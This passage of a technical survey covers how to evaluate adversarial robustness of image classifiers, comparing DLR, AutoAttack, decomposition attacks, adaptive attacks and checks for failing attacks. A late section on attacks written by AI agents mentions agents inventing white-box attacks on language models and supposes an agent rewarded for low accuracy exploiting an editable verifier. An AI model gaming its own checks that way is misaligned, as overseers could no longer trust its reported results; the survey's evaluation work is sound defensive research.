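The margin loss gives the slopes of the correct class and the runner-up equal weight. The DLR loss gives the correct class's slope the weight s₂ − s₃, which is close to zero when the top two wrong classes are almost tied. With logits of 5, 1.1 and 1, the correct class's slope counts a fortieth as much as the runner-up's. Label smoothing trains a network to produce such near-ties, so for these networks the DLR loss largely removes the term that points the margin loss in the wrong direction. The DLR loss also raises the runner-up's logit while lowering the next class's, which makes a single target stand out. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation, but it fits their results.

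The targeted version replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class t:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac12\,(s_3+s_4)}.$$

It needs a different denominator because, whenever t was the third-ranked class, the numerator would equal minus the original denominator. The loss would then stay at −1 as the image changed, which would make it useless.

When the target class scores below the average of the third- and fourth-ranked classes, the sign of the correct class's term flips, so the attack starts by raising the correct logit. Ma and colleagues found an image for which an attack on Adversarial Interpolation could succeed this way, even though raising the correct logit seems counterproductive.

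The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. For a two-class classifier, such as the ballot readers, the evaluator can use the difference between the two logits.

### Which part of the attack made the difference

The individual results show how differently the four attacks performed on models with misleading gradients.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
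|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's model | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| SENSE | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left Adversarial Interpolation with 71.40% accuracy, despite having full access to the gradient. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, lowered accuracy slightly further, to 66.88%. The other two attacks, both gradient-based, lowered it to less than 40%. The attack's objective therefore mattered more than its access to the gradient.

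Comparing the first two columns isn't quite fair, because the targeted attack takes nine times as many steps. Croce and Hein also ran Auto-PGD with five restarts on three untargeted losses, which makes the effect of the loss clearer. The next table shows the results, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's model | 45% | 46% | 46% | 44% |
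| SENSE | 55% | 53% | 48% | 36% |
| Feature Scattering | 62% | 52% | 49% | 37% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 69% | 64% | 49% | 38% |

Replacing the margin loss with DLR lowers the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation by 15 points when the search and number of steps stay the same. Targeting each wrong class separately lowers it by another 12 points, though the targeted attack also takes almost twice as many steps as five untargeted restarts. The choice of loss hardly matters on Mądry's model.

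Targeting alone isn't enough on every model. Ma and colleagues ran a PGD attack that used the margin loss to target one wrong class after another. Feature Scattering kept 43.37% accuracy under this attack, close to its 37.29% under targeted DLR, but Adversarial Interpolation kept 66.30%, compared with 37.53% under targeted DLR. The margin attack also used small fixed steps, which probably explains some of this gap.

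The DLR loss isn't always the best choice. On the level-set model, whose large logits make cross-entropy ineffective, Auto-PGD left about 40% accuracy with the margin loss and 44.5% with untargeted DLR. But across all the models that Croce and Hein tested under the L-infinity limit, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) succeeded for a different reason. It looks for the shortest way across the boundary between the correct class and the target, instead of maximising a loss within the limit. At each step it uses the gradients of the logits to approximate that boundary as flat. It may go outside the limit along the way and then shrink the change until it fits. Ma and colleagues observed that FAB's first steps outside the limit reduce the imbalance in the gradients, although the imbalance tends to return as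 the change shrinks.

FAB and RayS both minimise distance, but only FAB uses gradients. FAB left the three falsely robust models with 35% to 39% accuracy, compared with 42% to 47% for RayS, so access to gradients does help once the objective is sound.

Each of the four attacks fails badly on some model. On a 2020 network by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, although the true figure is zero. FAB broke no additional images on the network by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack did best. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four and is the best choice for an evaluator with time to run only one. It came within 12 points of the best attack on all 49 deterministic models in the main comparison.

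### The margin decomposition attack

AutoAttack avoids imbalanced gradients partly by luck, since Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to deal with the scale of the logits. The margin decomposition attack of Ma and colleagues addresses the imbalance directly. It uses the two terms of the margin loss, z_max and −z_y, separately before combining them:

$$L_k=\begin{cases} z_{\max} & \text{in the first stage of even-numbered restarts}\\ -z_y & \text{in the first stage of odd-numbered restarts}\\ z_{\max}-z_y & \text{in the second stage of every restart.}\end{cases}$$

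The first stage takes 20 steps and the second takes 80. In both, the step size starts at 2ε and falls smoothly towards zero. Each restart begins at a new random point, and the attack keeps the image with the highest margin loss. The targeted version replaces z_max with the logit of a wrong class that changes with each restart.

In the one-dimensional example of imbalanced gradients, a first stage that raises only the rival logit moves x left, toward the adversarial region. The second stage then starts on the correct side of the dip that stopped PGD.

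Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble by replacing two parts of AutoAttack, targeted DLR and Square Attack, with the two versions of their own attack. They reran AutoAttack for comparison.

| Model | Untargeted decomposition | Targeted decomposition | Ensemble with decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENSE | 39.91% | 34.87% | 33.84% | 34.19% |
| Feature Scattering | 42.16% | 36.72% | 36.25% | 36.65% |
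| Adversarial Interpolation | 45.07% | 37.54% | 36.55% | 36.46% |

The untargeted attack removes most of the overestimate from the PGD figures, which were between 60% and 73% on these models in the same study. Some of this reduction comes from the attack's large first steps. Croce and Hein's PGD with the ordinary margin loss and constant steps of 2ε left Adversarial Interpolation with 57.87%, so the two-stage loss and the gradually shrinking step size account for up to 13 more points of the reduction.

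An experiment on Adversarial Interpolation shows that the order of the stages matters. The untargeted attack broke 45.18% of the test images with the separate terms first and the full margin loss second, but only 43.17% with the order reversed. The separate terms alone broke 44.53%, so they accounted for nearly all of the attack's success.

The ensemble with decomposition gave lower accuracy than AutoAttack on 13 of 17 models, the same on two and higher on two. No difference exceeded 0.4 points. This close agreement between ensembles with different main attacks makes it less likely that either missed many adversarial examples on these models. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both ensembles include FAB and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

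When an adversarially trained network fails the RayS check, a sensible next step is to run AutoAttack on the full test set, add the decomposition attack, and count an image as robust only if every attack, including RayS, fails on it. Any verified RayS success on an image that AutoAttack failed to break lowers the estimate further and suggests that the new figure is also too high.

### When AutoAttack overestimates robustness

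AutoAttack's fixed budget is too small for some models. Xiao and colleagues' network uses an activation function that passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, so AutoAttack had overstated the network's robustness by about ten points. Square Attack had already beaten every gradient-based attack in the original AutoAttack run, which was a warning that the initial estimate might be too high.

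Since September 2021, AutoAttack's code has automatically checked for cases in which its standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. Evaluators should report any warnings along with the figure. A lack of warnings does not prove that the estimate is reliable, and neither does the absence of the five signs of obfuscated gradients.

Even on ordinary robust networks, other attacks can usually improve somewhat on AutoAttack. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program called AutoAE to choose the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They built one ensemble for the L-infinity limit and one for L2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and ran them without adjustment on 45 leading defences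 from RobustBench.

The ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and another automatically built attack on 44 of the 45. On 29, they gave a lower robust accuracy than any previously known. The candidate attacks were the same kinds that AutoAttack uses, so a good part of the gain came from choosing and combining them better.

RobustBench allows for such corrections. For each model, of which there were more than 120 by 2022, the leaderboard gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that any evaluation has established. RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites outside evaluations, especially of models that trigger an AutoAttack warning. The best known accuracy is the better figure to use, but like the others it is an upper bound.

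A weak defence can also pass a fixed test if it happens to block the attacks in it. For example, a weak defence can pass AutoAttack if it uses randomness or some other feature to stop FAB and Square Attack, and a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, to stop Auto-PGD. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, but AutoAttack cannot.

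This is why researchers write adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. Defences that add something at test time usually need one, but an adversarially trained classifier usually doesn't, because it differs from an ordinary classifier only in how it was trained.

AutoAttack has settings for random defences. It averages 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and 20 outputs at each step of Square Attack, and it leaves out FAB, whose images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can return them to the correct class. With these settings, Croce and Hein reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of ME-Net, which reconstructs a randomly masked image before classifying it, from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR on most of the random models. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the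 model's confidence in the correct class after the first error, so the image is more likely to fool the model again on the next run.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence from 2024 shows how much AutoAttack's result can differ from that of an adaptive attack. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise and feeds them all to one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score the classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest value for each class.

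The defence had other evidence in its favour besides a good AutoAttack result. When an attacker changed a blank image without limit to make the model classify it as a cat, the resulting image had features of a cat. Many robust models have gradients that produce such features, so the images seemed to show that attackers could follow the gradient and that the model was robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code. They then attacked it at 8/255 on 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes.

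| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin-type loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

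The biggest improvement on CIFAR-10 came from using a simple average instead of CrossMax to create the adversarial images, then testing them on the real defence. CrossMax passes on only one layer's value for each class, and the chosen layer can change with the image. An average changes more smoothly and lets the attacker target all the layers at once. If CrossMax had made the model robust, images made without it should have had little effect on the complete defence.

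With 100 images, the margin of error is about 10 points for the AutoAttack figure on CIFAR-10 and 6 points for the lowest one, far less than the 51-point gap. Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques. Plain PGD with 500 steps already beat AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped average out the noise.

The first version by Zhang and colleagues had the opposite error. It reported accuracy near zero, but each of the attack's rounds, of which there were up to 20, measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found changes of 8 levels after the first round, about 16 after the second and about 31 after the fourth. After 20 rounds, the changes could reach 160 levels. Comparing the final image with the original,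 as in the check with RayS, would have revealed the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images and tested them with a separate program that contained only the original defence and data.

Fort disputes that the defence has so little robustness. A stronger version of the model retained more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against attacks that stayed within the limit. This is compatible with the 13.6% result because the two groups tested different networks, and Fort calls the 20% figure preliminary. It is also less than half of the 48% that the defence's designers claimed.

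Fort also questions what such attacks prove. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes to choose from. Most people made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. If a change alters what people see, it is debatable whether the model's answer is an error. But two selected images and a restricted list of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial images contained recognisable features of the wrong class. Fort's objection concerns whether 8/255 is a good limit and doesn't affect whether the model meets a claim made at that limit.

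### Other defences that need adaptive attacks

Non-random components can also defeat standard gradient attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a network with an added front end that is fully differentiable and still resists them. It also notes that adding Square Attack, or a version of PGD that estimates gradients from queries, may not help against randomised ensembles. Both safeguards in AutoAttack can therefore fail on the same defence.

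Diffusion-based purification is a more prominent example. It adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise, ideally along with the adversarial change. It is hard to attack because the attacker has to compute gradients through many random steps. In *AUTO-ART* (2026), a survey and software framework for robustness testing, Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues broke such defences in 2025 by using correct gradients and enough random samples. Earlier evaluations had used faulty gradients and too few samples. The attack also worked when the defence purified each image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri also reports that a second group confirmed the result with a separate framework, DiffHammer.

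Talluri's survey is second-hand and contains mistakes, such as crediting the wrong researchers with discovering imbalanced gradients. The conclusion is still plausible, because the same thing happened to PixelDefend in 2018. Talluri suggests testing randomised defences with at least 50 draws. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from averaging more than 100 gradients per step.

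### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so many published defences are never tested with one. AI agents may change this. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language models can carry out these attacks. The agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce adversarial images. A program then scores the attack automatically by running the defence on those images.

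They started from almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and narrowed them down to 211 suitable defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, even after several hours of work. The final set contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

In that first version of the study, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher figures in the later conference version. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, and a combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%.

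Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are a poor guide to what an agent can do at the end of 2026. The tested models' training data could also have included published attacks on some of the defences. This seems to have helped little at the time, because giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly raise its success rate.

The benchmark is less informative about falsely robust adversarially trained networks. Carlini and colleagues included only one or a few variants of adversarial training because they thought an attack on one would very probably work on the others. SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation are exceptions, because the PGD attack that works on Mądry's model fails on them.

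*Claudini* (2026) uses agents to invent attack algorithms. The agents received a library of existing attacks with their results, proposed a new method, tested it under a fixed computing budget and tried to improve on it. The resulting white-box attacks on language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods. An evaluator could set up the same loop for an image defence, with robust accuracy as the score.

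The loop would need a verification program that the agent can't change. Otherwise, an agent rewarded for low accuracy could benefit from the kind of mistake that let changes grow to 160 levels. If the agent's images pass verification, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the attack.

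## Testing whether the attack itself works

High robust accuracy can come from a robust model or a weak attack, and an evaluator can't tell which from the accuracy alone. RayS and AutoAttack search for adversarial examples that an earlier attack missed. An evaluator can also test the earlier attack directly by running it on a network that is known to have an adversarial example within ε.

### The binarization test

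Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a network out of the defended one. They keep every layer except the last, because those layers usually contain whatever makes the model hard to attack, and train a new last layer with only two classes. For each test image, the test has five steps:

1. Draw many random images inside the limit, and plant one or a few at its corners, where every pixel value has changed by exactly ε.
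2. Run them all through the kept layers and record the features, which are the numbers that reach the last layer.
3. Train a linear readout that puts the test image and the inner images in one class and the planted images in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class network.
5. Try random images from within the limit, about as many as the attack's queries.

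Each planted image is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none has missed at least one. The test score is the share of test images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new readout so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. Otherwise, an attack that fails because of very large logits could pass the test and still fail on the real model.

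The success rate of the random images in step 5 measures how hard the test is. If they succeed almost as often as the attack, passing the test is not evidence that the attack works. The test can also be harder than the real problem, so that even a strong attack fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest settings and easing them until the attack almost always succeeds. If no settings allow this, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the evaluator checks that random sampling does much worse at the same settings.

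One of these settings is the distance between the readout's boundary and the planted image. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, reducing this distance lowered the success rates of random sampling, PGD and Auto-PGD, while FAB still succeeded every time. The test correctly identified FAB as the strongest attack, since on the real defence FAB left 0.71% accuracy, compared with 8.16% for Auto-PGD and 32.32% for PGD.

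### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images to apply the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were flawed. Eleven of those evaluations failed the test.

The lowest reported score, 0.04, was for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had one. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, which had not frozen the batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals inside the network, and leaving them unfrozen made the model behave differently during the attack. Freezing them and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps gave a perfect score of 1.0. The corrected attack also cut the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

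The other newly broken defence, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack on it has to fool the classifier without setting off the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted image. In the inverted version, the detector rejects the planted image, and the attack has to find a rejected image. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

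The test also works on newer defences. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere", and the attack succeeded only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, most of which disappeared when they fixed the model's random noise. Either result would have been reason to distrust the 62% robust accuracy that AutoAttack measured on CIFAR-10, even before anyone had written a stronger attack.

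### Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scattering

The original evaluation of Adversarial Interpolation failed the test, even though Zimmermann and colleagues had made it easier by planting ten images instead of one. The stronger attack they used for comparison, one of the four in AutoAttack, scored higher but also failed. They take this as a sign that a still better attack probably exists. They may be right, but the ensemble of Ma and colleagues, which relies on different main attacks, left this model with almost the same accuracy as AutoAttack did, so the test may have been harder than the real problem here.

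The original evaluation of Feature Scattering passed the test, although it had overestimated robust accuracy by about 24 points. Random sampling also succeeded on more than 75% of the images in the test, so passing was not evidence that the attack worked. Zimmermann and colleagues had already used 9,999 inner images for this model instead of the usual 999, and they suspect that it needed many more. The real model is much harder to fool, since Ma and colleagues found no adversarial examples for it by random sampling.

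The test may have been so easy because of how it draws its images. The inner images are uniformly random, so their pixel values change by only about half of ε on average, while every value in the planted image changes by the full ε. The inner images are therefore about 30ε from the original in straight-line distance, and the planted image is about 55ε away. If the features reflect how strong the noise is, the readout can separate the two groups by strength alone. Almost any corner of the allowed region, where every value changes by the full ε, would then count as adversarial. Zimmermann and colleagues also observed that random sampling did significantly better when it included corners, which fits this explanation. If it is right, strengthening the noise in the inner images would do more to make the test harder than adding more inner images would.

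The test can also miss problems that matter for these models. It has just one wrong class, so it can't show that cross-entropy overlooks the runner-up class or that an attack should target each wrong class in turn. It also can't use the DLR loss, which needs at least three classes. And because the test discards the original last layer, it may remove part of the imbalance between the correct and wrong logits that misleads PGD.

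The test can also miss bugs outside the attack. The other flawed evaluation that passed, for a defence by Sen and colleagues, treated the model's prediction as the correct label, so on images the model already got wrong, the attack could correct the mistake. This bug has no effect in the test network, where the prediction and the correct label always agree at the start.

Jung and Szyller also plant failures, but in the training data. They mislabelled 1% of the training images as canaries, then used 20-step PGD to try to restore the true labels of the canaries that each network had learned. PGD succeeded for about nine in ten under Mądry's method and MART, but for only 64.29% under TRADES, although the three networks had similar robust accuracies. A canary is not guaranteed to be restorable within ε, so the lower rate for TRADES could mean that its canaries are more robust or that PGD missed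 some solutions. The binarization test avoids this ambiguity. The audit also requires retraining the network.

### Six indicators of attack failure

When an attack fails, its run often shows signs of the failure. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) presents automatic checks for six of these signs and suggests a remedy for each.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
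|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Replace the faulty component with a smooth approximation |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a different image | Return the best image found |
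| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Use a better substitute or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit | Change the loss |

The two numerical thresholds apply to simple ratios. For unstable predictions, the evaluator measures the loss L₀ at the image and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, and computes

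$$V=\min\Big\{\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\,1\Big\}.$$

For incomplete optimisation, let M_t be the best loss the attack has reached by step t of n. The ratio is

$$D=\frac{|M_n-M_{n-10}|}{\max_t M_t-\min_t M_t}.$$

If the best loss improved by 10 over the whole run and by 0.2 in the last ten steps, D is 2% and the indicator triggers.

The evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images before running the attack, because a problem with either would make the attack useless. The next three indicators use the record of the completed run. If the attack fails and none of these indicators has triggered, the evaluator removes the limit on perturbation size and attacks ten images again.

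Pintor and colleagues found silent success in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four libraries they describe as the most used for such attacks. All four returned the last image of a run, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model.

They then re-evaluated seven defences and an adversarially trained control model on 100 images each. The table shows robust accuracy in the original evaluation and after they applied the remedies.

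| Defence | Original | Indicators triggered | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 0% |
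| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 3% |
| Adversarial training (control) | 48% | None | – |

Every flawed evaluation triggered at least two indicators, and the control triggered none. AutoAttack's fixed budget was too small for the k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues. The repaired attack reduced that network's robust accuracy to 9%, close to the 8.0% that Croce and Hein reached with a longer Square Attack.

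The verdicts don't seem sensitive to the exact thresholds. The ratio V was at least 0.4 for the two unstable defences and below 0.04 for the others, so any threshold from 10% to 30% would have given the same verdicts. But Pintor and colleagues calibrated the thresholds on the same models they used to demonstrate the indicators, and seven defences are a small sample.

The ballot classifiers of Mahmood and colleagues would trigger the indicator for unavailable gradients. Mahmood and colleagues also found that Auto-PGD's results on a VGG-16 network didn't consistently rise or fall as ε grew. That points to a failing attack, since every image allowed under a small ε is also allowed under a larger one. However, none of the six indicators compares results at different values of ε.

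### An attack that converges in the wrong direction

SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation have usable gradients that lead PGD in the wrong direction. The one-dimensional example of imbalanced gradients shows how the indicators respond to this problem. PGD starts at 0, moves right and stops at 0.5, while the adversarial examples lie to the left of −1.125. Five of the six indicators give no warning, because the gradient at 0 is available, changing x by 0.001 changes the margin loss by only 0.05%, the attack never passes through an adversarial example, it uses no substitute model, and its loss stops improving once it reaches 0.5. The sixth indicator detects the failure because PGD stays at 0.5, where the margin loss peaks, even with no limit on the perturbation size.

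On the real models, even the sixth indicator would probably miss the problem. Pintor and colleagues didn't test these three, but Ma and colleagues ran PGD on them with a limit of 255/255, and it succeeded on every image. Following the gradient eventually leads to an adversarial example, but not one within 8/255. All six indicators could therefore give no warning about a model whose measured robust accuracy is more than 20 points too high.

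The sixth indicator also triggers on models whose figures have held up much better. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust models, and the unconstrained attack failed on at least two of the ten images for each model. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. They were right about MMA, which kept 47% to 49% accuracy under Auto-PGD, whereas Croce and Hein had already measured 41.44% with AutoAttack. But MMA triggered the indicator on only two images, the fewest of the six. A model by Rebuffi and colleagues triggered it on four or five, although its 64% to 65% accuracy under Auto-PGD is close to the AutoAttack figures of 64.58% and 66.56% that Talluri lists for two networks by the same group. The number of failures is therefore a poor guide to the size of the overestimate. The control's clean result isn't fully comparable with these results because it came from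 ordinary PGD.

Other measurements of an attack's path are limited in similar ways. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures, using 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The loss levelled off before the last step at both perturbation limits tested. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similarly consistent gradients from step to step. A smooth loss curve that levels off therefore shows that the attack has converged, but not how robust the model is.

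Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the models better. But this measure still depends on PGD finding adversarial examples. If PGD misses them, no misclassification occurs and the model again looks robust.

### How the checks compare with RayS

The table shows which checks flagged each of four models with overestimated robustness. The five signs are the 2018 checklist for obfuscated gradients. A dash means that the studies described here don't report the result.

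| Model | Five signs | Binarization test | Six indicators | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENSE | No warning | – | – | Warning |
| Feature Scattering | No warning | No warning (test too easy) | – | Warning |
| Adversarial Interpolation | No warning | Warning | – | Warning |
| MMA | – | – | Warning from one | No warning |

RayS has the best record on the first three models, and its results are the easiest to use because each success directly lowers the estimate of robust accuracy. It needs only predicted labels, but it takes many queries and doesn't show why the earlier attack failed.

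The binarization test needs the attack's code and access to the network's last layer, and it trains a new readout for every image. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 GPU hours for all their experiments. A failed test shows that the attack is too weak to support the reported robust accuracy. It doesn't produce a lower figure, and the reported one may still be correct. Because the test can reveal a weak attack without needing a stronger one, it is useful for detectors and noisy models on which RayS works badly.

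It can also test hard-label attacks. An evaluator who suspects that RayS has too few queries could run it on the two-class network. If RayS passed, that would be only mild reassurance, because RayS searches the corners of the limit, where the planted images lie.

The indicators take the least computation of the three checks, since they mostly use information that the attack has already computed. They are also the only check that suggests how to repair the attack. RobustBench flags a model when Square Attack beats the gradient attacks, and Pintor and colleagues argue that the indicators find the same problems without a computationally heavy query attack. That is plausible for noisy or missing gradients. RayS is still useful for models like SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, where Square Attack didn't beat the best gradient attacks and the indicators would probably give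 no warning.

An adequate evaluation should pass all these checks, but passing them doesn't make an evaluation adequate. The binarization test shows only that an attack can find adversarial examples in a modified network, and the original network may be harder to attack. The indicators rule out only six known failures. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can reveal bugs but can't prove there are none. RayS can miss the same adversarial examples as PGD, as it did on MMA.

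### Automated testing tools

Even a well-known attack can fail because of the software that runs it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. AttackBench gives every attack the same computing budget. It also keeps the best image from each run, which prevents "silent success", where an attack finds an image that fools the network but returns one that doesn't.

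For each attack, AttackBench plots a model's accuracy against ε. It then builds a best-known curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each ε. An attack's optimality is 100% if its curve matches the best-known one, and falls as the area between the two curves grows.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A report that a model survived "Auto-PGD" is therefore incomplete without the library and settings used.

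A high score doesn't guarantee that an attack works on a new defence. The best-known curve comes from the attacks in the benchmark, so an adversarial example that they all miss doesn't lower any of their scores. The overall ranking also averages over the nine networks, which can hide a failure on an unusual model.

Talluri's AUTO-ART checks for gradient masking before it runs its main attacks. It looks for three signals: an average gradient length above 0.1, a gap of more than 15 points between white-box and black-box attacks, and a gradient that is too sensitive to noise. It issues a warning when at least two are present. Talluri reports that the full screening detected 92% of 12 set-ups with known masking. Without the gradient-length signal, the rate fell to 67%.

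This is weak evidence, because Talluri set the gradient-length threshold so that it would reach 92% on those same 12 set-ups. The signal also treats long gradients as suspicious, but in some failures, those of the level-set model and the ballot classifiers, the gradients had shrunk to almost nothing. Among ten RobustBench models, it flagged one trained with fast adversarial training, whose reported robust accuracy was only about three points above the figure AutoAttack gave.

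The gap between white-box and black-box attacks is more promising, but it depends on which attacks the evaluator compares. If the evaluator compares PGD on the margin loss with RayS, Chen and Gu's results would put SENSE and Adversarial Interpolation above the threshold but not Feature Scattering. With Square Attack in place of RayS, none of them would be above it. None of the three signals measures imbalanced gradients, which Talluri describes as a separate problem from obfuscated gradients.

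AUTO-ART also estimates a model's robustness without attacking it, by comparing the distance between classes in the network's features with the spread within each class. Ranking the ten models by this estimate gave largely the same order as AutoAttack (rank correlation 0.82). Talluri says the estimate is about 30 times faster, but gives the time for a full AutoAttack run as about 360 seconds in one place and 1,080 to 5,420 seconds in another. A fairer test of both the estimate and the warnings would use SENSE, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation, which were not among the ten models and whose robustness is already known to have been overestimated.

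## False robustness that appears during training

In adversarial training, the random seed determines choices such as the network's initial weights, the order of the images and the noise that starts each training attack. With some methods, changing only the seed can turn a sound model into a falsely robust one, so checking the model from one run doesn't show whether the model from another is sound.

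### Two TRADES runs with the same settings

The published robustness figure for the TRADES model on CIFAR-10 has largely held up. But in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained many networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100 and found that some runs produced falsely robust models. The two runs below differ only in their seed.

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
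|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable run scores more than four points higher under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Choosing between the two networks by PGD accuracy would therefore have meant keeping the less robust one. The same mistake can happen within a single run. Researchers commonly save the network after every epoch (one pass through the training images) and publish the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which favours epochs in which PGD fails.

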